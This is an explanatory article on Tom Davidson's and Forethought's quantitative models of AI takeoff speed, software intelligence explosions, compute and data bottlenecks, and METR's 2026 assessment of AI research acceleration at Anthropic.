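# Tom Davidson and Forethought on when AI research will be automated and how fast progress would then be

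## The 2023 report on takeoff speeds

The researcher Tom Davidson builds quantitative models of how artificial intelligence (AI) progresses once AI systems do much of AI research. His models centre on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. Futurists had argued over this loop for decades, mostly in words. Davidson expressed it in the equations that economists use for growth and automation and gave every term a number, so that anyone who disagrees can change a number and see how the results change.

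Davidson began this work at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. In a June 2021 report, he asked whether advanced AI could cause explosive economic growth. Benjamin Jones, who reviewed it, called it thought-provoking and balanced. The report on takeoff speeds followed in 2023. Davidson is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how people could prepare for very rapid AI progress. He appears in that role in Forethought's 2026 podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*.

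### The basic concepts

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test ideas for new ones. Software covers every other source of AI progress: algorithms, data, fine-tuning, and the tools and prompts that people build around a model. The 2023 model includes only better ideas and algorithms for training. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If the algorithms of 2025 are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, one operation in 2025 counts as ten operations in 2020.

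Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include anything a brain does at work, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he weighted each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough compute to run enough copies to replace everyone doing the task. AI could reach either milestone before organisations actually use it to automate these tasks.

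At the starting point, AI would be doing 20% of the world's labour. That work would be worth about $10 trillion a year, since the world economy produces about $100 trillion and roughly half of that pays for labour. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and by 50% the transformation would already be under way.

### The gap and the speed of crossing it

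Davidson took his first assumption from Bio Anchors, an earlier Open Philanthropy report by Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that, with 2020 algorithms, some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train AI that can do every cognitive task, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. His median estimate with 2020 algorithms is 10^36 FLOP, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. His best guess for AI that can do 20% of the tasks is 10^32 FLOP, which is four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) lower, though he thinks a gap of anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible.

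The evidence for that figure is weak, as he acknowledges. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as its predecessor GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which suggests five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains suggests a smaller number. A brain 10% larger is associated with about five more IQ points. Extending that trend (heroically, in his word) to a brain ten times larger gives a gain of about 120 points and a gap of only one or two orders of magnitude. The gap will also be smaller if fitting AI into part of a job is nearly as hard as handing over the whole job, because the first 20% will then come late and the rest soon after.

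How fast do developers cross the gap? The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of the efficiency of the algorithms, the FLOP that a dollar buys and the dollars spent. The growth rates of the three therefore add up:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

Davidson expected investment to surge once companies and governments "wake up" to the value of AI, which in his model happens when AI could automate 6% of tasks. Spending on the largest training run then roughly triples each year until developers can no longer claim a growing share of the world's AI chips, after which it doubles about every three years. He modeled progress in chips and algorithms by fitting curves to historical data. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had produced roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative spending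 on software research had produced roughly 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. If cumulative software spending grows by 25% a year, algorithms become twice as efficient about every 2.2 years.

In the central case, the gap is four orders of magnitude. Moving a larger share of the world's chips onto the largest run can cover one of the four. The other three have to come from better chips, better algorithms and a larger output of chips, which together add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts about eight years. If the gap is only two orders of magnitude, the share of chips still covers one, the other sources have to add just one more, and takeoff lasts two to three years. Halving the gap therefore cuts the length of takeoff to about a third. Takeoff would also be shorter if the other sources grew faster. If they added 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, the eight years in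 the central case would shrink to about four.

### What partial automation adds

That calculation leaves out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development, but Davidson's full simulation includes it. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which lets readers change the settings. At each time step, the simulation converts the effective compute of the largest training run into a share of tasks that AI can do. AI then takes over those tasks in the economy and in hardware and software research. Chips and algorithms improve faster and budgets grow faster, which makes the next training run larger than it would otherwise have been.

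Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in a field of research. The researchers move to the other half, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and output doubles, provided AI keeps up on its own half. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI can do much more than keep up, because a great many copies can run at once, but the tasks that still need people limit how much this helps. A parameter called ρ (rho) sets the strength of this bottleneck. At Davidson's best guess of −0.5, the largest possible gain is the cube of the smallest. Output is then multiplied by 1.25 to about 2 when a fifth of the tasks are automated, by 2 to 8 when half are, and by 4 to 64 when three quarters are.

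So research can speed up severalfold while people still do a good part of it. Davidson also expects AI research to be somewhat easier to automate than other work: by the time AI could do 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already be doing 40% of those in AI research. Physical inputs limit the speedup, because hardware research needs equipment and software research needs compute for experiments. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no additional equipment would speed up hardware research by at most about a hundredfold.

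With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the simulation gives a takeoff of about 12 years if AI does none of the research. (This is longer than the eight years above because the simulation includes some further delays.) When the simulation includes automation, takeoff lasts about five years.

### The forecasts

Since almost every input is a guess, Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from his ranges. The median takeoff was 2.9 years. It was shorter than five years partly because a wide gap cannot occur with low training requirements, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. In some runs, AI research was also much easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which shortened takeoff further. Davidson then adjusted the results by eye, adding some probability of sudden leaps and some extra time for delays in deploying AI.

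| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100%, simulation | Years from 20% to 100%, Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The 2023 forecast gave a median year of 2043 for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks, with a 10% chance that it would come before 2030 and a 20% chance after 2070. Bio Anchors had a median of 2053 with the same training requirements. Most of the difference comes from the feedback loop and faster growth in spending. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10^36 FLOP to about 10^31, the median year moved to 2033 and the median takeoff shrank to 1.7 years. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote in November 2026 that the full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought and approaching faster.

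Davidson expected clearly superhuman AI less than a year after full automation, unless people chose to go slower. Scott Alexander reproduced a calculation that illustrates this in his 2023 review of the report on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If 20,000 good researchers need two years to double the efficiency of AI software, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If the work is 100 times harder by the time AI can do all of it, a doubling would take 4 million. A developer that used 10^32 FLOP on a four-month training run would have enough chips to run about 100 million copies of the resulting AI on a tenth of them, if each copy needs 10^16 FLOP per second. Those copies would do 4 million researcher-years of work in about two weeks, though Davidson allowed a month. He noted that costly experiments and months-long training runs, among other things, could slow this down, but still thought a year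 would be enough.

### Why continuous progress can be fast

A gradual takeoff can still be fast, though much of the earlier debate had treated "gradual" and "slow" as the same thing. Alexander, who had done so himself, compared such a takeoff to Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on its face is much higher than the points a millimetre away. Davidson makes the same distinction in answer to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had argued in 2018 that takeoff would probably be continuous and slow. Davidson agrees that it will probably be continuous, and gives only about a 6% chance to a sudden jump around the human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. But he expects takeoff to be fast, because effective compute will be growing very quickly just when each further tenfold increase lets AI do a large share of the remaining tasks.

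Davidson argues against a very slow takeoff by saying that three beliefs are hard to hold together: AI short of full automation will be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, full automation does not need an extreme amount of compute, and decades will pass between the two. If AI is worth that much before full automation, investment will surge and AI will speed up its own development. The largest training run will then grow so quickly that, unless full automation needs an extreme amount of compute, it will arrive within about ten years. Someone who expects a takeoff of several decades therefore has to believe that the last tasks are extraordinarily hard to automate.

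If the requirement for full automation is held fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner. With a wider gap, AI able to do 20% of the tasks takes less compute to train, so it arrives earlier and has longer to speed up progress toward full automation.

### Objections to the inputs

In *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, Trent Kannegieter accepts the feedback loop but argues for later dates. The equation for effective compute has no term for data, and he expects data quality to suffer as AI-generated text fills the internet and copyright suits close off sources. He doubts that more compute alone could have given the algorithms of 2020 the ability to reason abstractly. He also thinks the model overstates how much automation will raise economic output, and therefore research funding. He estimates that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the chipmaker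 TSMC is based, would cause a further delay of 20 months.

His remaining argument concerns what Davidson calls the parallelisation penalty. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate work and wait for one another. The model therefore raises research input to a power below one. At the default of 0.7, doubling the input multiplies progress by about 1.6. Kannegieter tried 0.1, which lowers that multiple to 1.07. This moved full automation in the best-guess scenario from 2040 to 2045. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the same change with his own preferred settings and got a delay of three years. Five years is a short delay for a change that makes extra researchers almost useless, but Alexander found that a value near zero also removes the explosive acceleration at the end.

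Davidson replied in the comments under the review. He called his assumptions about economic output "aggressive and unrealistic" but thought the fraction of output that people invest matters more than the total. He agreed about the direction of the effect of data, but noted that synthetic text might be better than random text from the internet. He suspected that reasoning improves with scale, and conceded that full automation might need new algorithms, which could delay it significantly. Kannegieter's evidence on this point came from models of 2022 and 2023, so it is a poor guide to those of 2026. Davidson also argued that the penalty for adding researchers should be smaller for AI than for people, because a growing field has to hire weaker researchers, while every copy of an AI is equally good. He added that if many workers in parallel really are inefficient, a developer can run fewer copies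 at higher speed.

The anonymous reviewer who filled in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objected to how Davidson estimated the gap. In the reviewer's view, the relevant gap is between the economically useful task that is easiest for AI and the one that is hardest. Evidence about brain size, or about progress within a single game such as Go, gives at best a lower limit on that gap. The reviewer thought Davidson seemed to be averaging several lower limits when he should have used the highest. Using the highest would make the gap wider and takeoff slower.

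The same reviewer thought takeoff could just as well be far faster, because the model treats a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier on compute. In measurements, the advantage of transformers, the design behind current language models, over older LSTM networks grows with the size of the training run. Between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP, that advantage would grow by a factor of about 150, which a fixed multiplier would leave out. The reviewer also saw a fair chance that a new technique, similar to having a model reason step by step before it answers, would bring full automation within the decade.

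Investment was the first input to look out of date. The model had spending surge around 2034, which Alexander already thought was far too late in June 2023. He was also suspicious of the 2043 date, because the model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, and a forecaster choosing that many tends to adjust them until the answer looks sane, meaning close to what everyone already expects. He trusted the three-year takeoff more because nobody had a prior expectation for it to match.

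## The two 2025 papers on a software intelligence explosion

In the 2023 model, chips and algorithms improve while budgets grow, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Davidson's two 2025 papers isolate a single loop, in which AI improves AI software while the stock of compute stays the same. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth (now at the AI Policy Institute) and Davidson asked whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all of the research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how fast progress would become and how far it would go.

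### ASARA and the fixed stock of compute

Both papers start from ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation), meaning AI that can do all the work of human AI researchers. The term could cover anything from AI that barely replaces each researcher to AI that replaces each one with a million better ones, and Davidson and Houlden chose a definition in between. Their ASARA can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies the research labour by 900.

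As in the 2023 calculation, the chips used for one large training run could run far more copies than that. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Eth and Davidson, estimate how many OpenAI could run. Its chips can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

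A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration in AI progress caused by AI improving AI software, with the stock of compute held fixed. Eth and Davidson held compute fixed because sceptics usually argue that hardware would limit the acceleration, since new chips need factories that take years to build. If software alone can sustain the acceleration, that objection fails, and rules that use training compute to identify dangerous models would quickly go out of date. The assumption is conservative in this respect, because companies would in reality keep buying chips.

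### The toy model and the threshold

Eth and Davidson explain the loop with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need 4.5 months to write 18. In that case, doublings take longer and longer even though the workforce keeps growing.

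Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers write the next three papers in 1.5 months, and four researchers write the following 4.5 papers in 1.125 months. Every doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so the total time converges:

2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months

Efficiency would become infinite after eight months, which only means that something outside the toy model has to stop it first.

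Ideas get harder to find in both cases. If each doubling requires m times as many papers as the last, while the workforce doubles, each doubling takes m/2 times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates when m is below 2 and slows when it is above 2. At exactly 2, every doubling takes two months, so growth is exponential.

Eth and Davidson express the same condition in terms of r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy model, the running total of papers also eventually grows by a factor of m for each doubling of software. One doubling of software then takes log₂(m) doublings of cumulative effort, so r is 1/log₂(m). r is about 0.63 when m is 3, about 1.7 when m is 1.5, and 1 at the threshold.

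Outside the toy model, software covers capability as well as efficiency. An improvement counts as a doubling if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. Eth and Davidson calculated two cases in which the first doubling takes a month. With r at 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With r at 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even in the second case, where progress is slowing down, software improves by a factor of about 30 in under a year. That is roughly as fast as the best AI systems improve today, including the gains from growing hardware.

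### Estimating r

Since r relates software to research effort, whoever does the research, economists can estimate it from human work before ASARA exists. The 2023 report had already used a value of 1.25. For the 2025 papers, Davidson and his co-authors relied on Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, who fitted an equation from the growth economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

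A is the level of technology, I is research input and θ is a constant. A larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly, while λ measures how much more progress a larger research effort brings at a given moment. The returns to research, r, equal λ/β. For the efficiency of training computer vision systems, Erdil and colleagues estimated a median r of 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42.

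That estimate compares one average growth rate for efficiency with the number of people publishing in the field, which, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* acknowledges, amounts to updating on a single data point. Epoch had far better data for the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers record the gain from each change and the number of tests they run. Those data gave an estimate of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Epoch put the most weight on chess and did not think its results were strong evidence for a software explosion.

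Eth and Davidson put the most weight on computer vision because, like current AI and unlike the chess algorithms that Epoch studied, it relies on deep learning. The other central estimates were 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Their best guess, after allowing for gains that these measurements miss, was between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden went through the adjustments one at a time.

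| Adjustment | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 | Epoch's estimate |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable (× 2) | 2.8 | Judgement, between 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains (× 1.45) | 4 | Guess |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Guess |
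| Hardware stays at one scale (× 9/16) | 1.7 | Ratio of two measurements |
| Software is closer to its limits by 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 | Calculation from a guess about the limits |

The fifth row accounts for fixed hardware. Each time researchers got bigger computers, they could look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, and the first ones were probably easy to find. With fixed hardware, they lose that source of progress. To estimate the effect, Davidson and Houlden used an OpenAI study of image recognition, which tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance. OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch had found a doubling every nine months. Both figures are measurements, but attributing the whole difference to hardware scale is an assumption. For the last row, they assumed that software was ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that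 r would fall steadily from 1.7 to zero as software approached them. Three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 would then lower r by about 0.5.

The upward steps nearly triple r and the downward steps cut it to less than a third, so it ends up close to where it began. A final value one sixth lower would be exactly at the threshold. The largest upward step is also open to doubt. In LessWrong comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson calculated that his inputs imply researchers become four times as productive with every tenfold increase in effective training compute. A separate calculation gave 2.2 times, and he conceded that he might have given capability too much weight.

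Davidson and Houlden also estimated r without gains in capability and got 1 to 2, which they took as broad support for 1.2. But they did not apply their own reductions for fixed compute and fixed hardware scale to this estimate. Multiplying it by both 3/4 and 9/16, as in the table, would lower it to about 0.4 to 0.8.

Later data have not settled whether r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated Epoch's method for three fields of AI and got central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest was for language models, where the whole 90% interval lay above 1. When they replaced the count of papers with the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute, their figures implied an r just under 1. They also calculated that holding compute fixed could cut every estimate to a third, putting them all below 1. Chan and colleagues list errors in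 both directions. Past growth in compute may have inflated r, while most estimates ignore progress in fine-tuning and tools, which would make them too low.

### From a threshold to a speed

Whether r is above 1 determines only the direction of change. To get a speed, Davidson and Houlden added compute for experiments to Jones's equation:

growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

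L = dS

S is the level of software, R is research input, L is the labour of AI researchers and C is compute for experiments. The exponent α sets how much labour matters relative to compute, and a, b, c and d are constants. The third line closes the loop, because better software means proportionally more labour. With C fixed, the growth rate is proportional to S^(λα − β), so each doubling of software multiplies the next doubling time by 2^(β − λα). Davidson and Houlden write p for λα and define r as λα/β, which turns the rule into:

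next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

This r is smaller than Jones's λ/β because it counts only what labour adds while compute stays fixed. The toy model is the special case in which p is 1, so twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that p is about 0.3, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6. They take α to be 0.5 and λ, which sets the parallelisation penalty, to be 0.6, though they know of no good evidence for this value of λ. A low p makes changes in the pace of progress more gradual. If r is 3, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, compared with 63% in the toy model.

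Chan and colleagues used averages from Ho and Whitfill's estimates and did not account for compute or limits to software. In their example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half.

### The initial speed-up and the ceiling

Progress would jump as soon as a company deployed ASARA, before the loop had run once. One estimate from the growth model is that progress would become about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8. Having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 30^0.5, or 5.5. The gain from speed is larger because a faster researcher does not duplicate anyone's work.

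Surveys gave similar figures. Five AI researchers were asked directly how much software progress would speed up, and their answers averaged tenfold. When they estimated the sources of the gain separately, the total was 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI would have found the easiest improvements before ASARA arrived.

The ceiling is what they call effective limits, the point beyond which software cannot become more efficient on given hardware. They estimated how far away it is by comparing AI training with human learning. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, 30 years of learning take about 10^24 FLOP. Training ASARA might take 10^28 FLOP, so AI would have to become about four orders of magnitude more efficient (their range is two to six) to learn as efficiently as a person.

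They then listed ways to learn more efficiently than a brain does. A brain sees very little data for its size, and correcting that might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might give a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the physical constraints on neurons a factor of 3 to 100. The full list came to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, but they lowered the upper estimate to 10, partly because some of the gains might overlap. In total, software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after ASARA. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress.

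These are mostly guesses, and the largest gain Epoch had measured with confidence was about two orders of magnitude. One commenter noted that such measurements show how little compute developers need to reproduce an old capability, whereas the ceiling concerns how much capability they can get from the same compute. Davidson agreed that this weakened the case for a low ceiling. When he raised the top of the range above the brain from 10 to 16, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from about 15% to about 25%, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed.

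### The median case

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so eight times that pace is a doubling about every 11 days. With p at 0.3 and r at 1.2, the exponent in the rule is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05. Since 2^(−0.05) is 0.966, the second doubling is about 3% quicker than the first. After that the gain shrinks, because in the model r falls by the same amount at each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress begins to slow when r drops below 1, a sixth of the way to the ceiling.

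The paper is unclear about how many doublings that takes. In a footnote, Davidson and Houlden count four doublings per year of progress, so the median ceiling, 11 years of progress away, is 44 doublings away, and r drops below 1 after seven or eight. But they also assume that software alone doubles four times a year and accounts for only half of all progress. A year of overall progress would then equal eight doublings of software, and the median ceiling would be 88 doublings away. The larger count fits their results better, because ten years of overall progress would take 80 doublings, more than even the highest ceiling allows under the footnote's count.

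By either count, progress at its fastest is only about 15% to 35% faster than on the day of deployment, and the first year brings roughly three to four years of overall progress. Nearly all the speed in the median case comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop mainly keeps progress from slowing too soon.

### The simulation

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing each parameter's value at random from its range. They compared software progress after ASARA with recent progress from software and compute combined, so three years of combined progress in one year means six years of software progress. In a variant, the speed-up builds gradually over five years, and r and the distance to the ceiling start higher because the simulation begins earlier.

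| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months | Within one year, gradual variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | 57% | 41% | 59% |
| Ten years or more | 18% | 12% | 32% |

They round the main results to about 60% and 20% for one year, and warn against trusting more than one digit. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, but this time progress would start from AI that already matches human researchers. The simulation also assumes that nobody pauses to check the work, and that data and experiments don't limit progress more than they do in the equations.

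The roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates at all comes entirely from the range chosen for r. Davidson and Houlden centred the range on 1.2, set the bounds a factor of three away at 0.4 and 3.6, and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of it above 1. A range of the same width centred on 1.7 would give 74%, and one centred on 0.8 would give 40%.

The chance of three years of overall AI progress in one year depends as much on the initial speed-up as on later acceleration. A year of software progress at six times its recent pace would be enough without any acceleration, and 60% of the range from 2 to 32 lies above six on a logarithmic scale. Ten years of progress in one year is harder to reach, because r has to stay high while software improves most of the way to a distant ceiling.

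### Comparison with AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. Its forecasters estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, and how much AI would speed them up at each stage. In their median forecast, a superintelligent AI researcher arrives eight months after AI that outperforms the best human programmers (roughly ASARA), and AI becomes superintelligent in every cognitive field five months later.

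Davidson and Houlden converted these milestones into years of progress at recent rates, about six for the first step and perhaps four for the second. That makes ten years of progress in 13 months, and their model gives about a 20% chance of progress at least that fast. The conversion is rough because it depends on a guess about how much effective compute separates an average expert from the best one.

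The two forecasts also share some evidence, because Davidson and Houlden drew on the *AI 2027* team's interviews and estimates when they set the initial speed-up. According to a disclaimer added in December 2025, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

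## Bottlenecks, and the evidence from Anthropic in 2026

Critics suspect that compute, data and training time would limit automated research more than Davidson and Houlden's equations imply. AI companies hold the evidence that could settle the question. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let an outside evaluator examine some of it.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so millions of automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is zero, labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, and adding researchers without adding compute achieves nothing. If it is 1, doubling the labour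 always raises research input by the same percentage, however scarce compute is.

Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity to 1, which keeps the model simple because the weight on labour, α, then stays at 0.5 throughout. Economists have a more general equation that allows other values. With equal weights, and with labour L and compute C both starting at 1, it is:

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with elasticity 1/(1 − ρ)

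As in the 2023 model, the parameter ρ sets how badly unautomated tasks hold back the rest. As ρ approaches zero, the equation becomes the 2025 equation. If ρ is negative and compute is fixed, research input has an upper limit, however much labour is added. The last column below applies Davidson and Houlden's parallelisation penalty of 0.6.

| ρ | Elasticity | Largest possible gain in research input | Largest possible gain in the pace of software progress |
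|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No limit | No limit |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |

A lower elasticity also reduces r, the returns to software research, as labour grows, because each further addition contributes less. If ρ is −0.2 and r starts at 1.2, r falls to 1 once labour has grown a little more than fivefold, and progress no longer accelerates. ASARA would multiply labour by 900 on its first day. Progress would still jump at first, to about four times the earlier pace instead of about eight, but it would not accelerate after that. The case for an explosion is therefore sensitive to the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

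Davidson considered the objection in a 2025 note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, and did not find it decisive. He argued, among other things, that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability, and that better researchers choose their experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts and stop hopeless runs early. In November 2026 he still thought it plausible that compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

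Compute will not stay fixed, either. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider what happens when AI also designs better chips. They start from the 2023 report's finding that a doubling of cumulative hardware research had produced about five doublings of chip performance per dollar. They attribute 60% of that to human thought, which gives an r of 3. They double this to 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable AI, then lower it to about 4 because the easy improvements will be gone.

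The r values of separate loops add up, so chip design could raise the total above 1 even if software alone stays below it. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip design together, and 90% once robots also build the chips. They warn that the loops could fail together, because all of them weaken if extra intelligence turns out to help research little. An explosion that needs new chips and factories would also be slower, which would give governments more time to respond.

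### Algorithms that need scale

Small experiments save compute only if their results carry over to large models. Some of the field's best ideas would have looked poor in a small test. Forethought's podcast gives the examples of the transformer and mixture of experts (a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network). Both help only at large scale, so a researcher with little compute would have had good reason to drop them.

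Under Davidson and Houlden's definition of ASARA, automated researchers would have about 1/900 as much experimental compute per hour of research labour as researchers have now. The AI systems could pool their compute for a few large experiments, but most of them would then have little to do.

Davidson and Houlden made some allowance for this by lowering r from 3 to 1.7 for hardware that stays at one scale. Whether that is enough depends on what "scale" means. If an algorithm's advantage grows with effective compute, researchers can reach new scales through better software alone, and new algorithms will start to work there. If the advantage grows with the raw number of operations, researchers on fixed hardware will eventually run out of algorithms that suit it.

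### Training time and data

A better training algorithm does not make the AIs doing the research smarter until a developer trains a new model with it, and large training runs take months. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, software at first doubles about every 11 days, so the algorithms used in a three-month run would be about eight doublings out of date by the end.

When Davidson and Houlden included retraining in a variant of their simulation, the results barely changed. Developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run, and they can improve prompts, tools and fine-tuning without training a model from scratch.

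In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues more generally that growth towards a vertical asymptote, where the level becomes infinite at a finite date, requires the time for one trip round the loop to approach zero. In the toy model, the doublings add up to eight months because the time each one takes shrinks towards zero. If every doubling also needs a half-month training run, the first three take 2.5, 2 and 1.625 months, and none can take less than half a month, so there is no longer an asymptote.

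Progress could still be extremely fast. Software that doubles every half month improves by a factor of nearly 17 million in a year. Davidson and Houlden's forecast does not depend on progress approaching an asymptote, since their model has a ceiling. A long delay that developers cannot shorten would weaken their forecast more. If each cycle took three months and brought one doubling, software could never double more than four times a year, which is about its recent pace. But a single training run can include every improvement researchers have found since the last one, so a cycle could bring more than one doubling.

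Data might also run short. Language models learned mostly from text that people had already written, and adding researchers cannot increase that stock. AI can make its own practice material where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and much of coding. Elsewhere feedback is slow and scarce, so AI that excels in the lab might still disappoint in the real world. Davidson thinks neither problem would stop an explosion, and he titled a 2026 paper *Data Bottlenecks Won't Stop an Intelligence Explosion*. Human learning partly supports him. People become experts after reading a tiny fraction of what a language model reads, so better algorithms can make up for a good deal of missing data.

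Data is a bigger problem for Davidson's estimate of how far software can go. The largest gain on his list comes from giving a learner more data for its size than a brain gets. In the podcast, his colleague James Tillman doubts the estimate of that gain. The estimate relies on Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. By that rule, the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years.

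### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far on how AI affects the pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about AI and its risks had until then come from AI companies themselves.

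Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

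METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear answers, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

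The result depends a good deal on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

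The newer internal models make it hard to maintain that progress made a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looks only at public models could reach that conclusion. The internal models also raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

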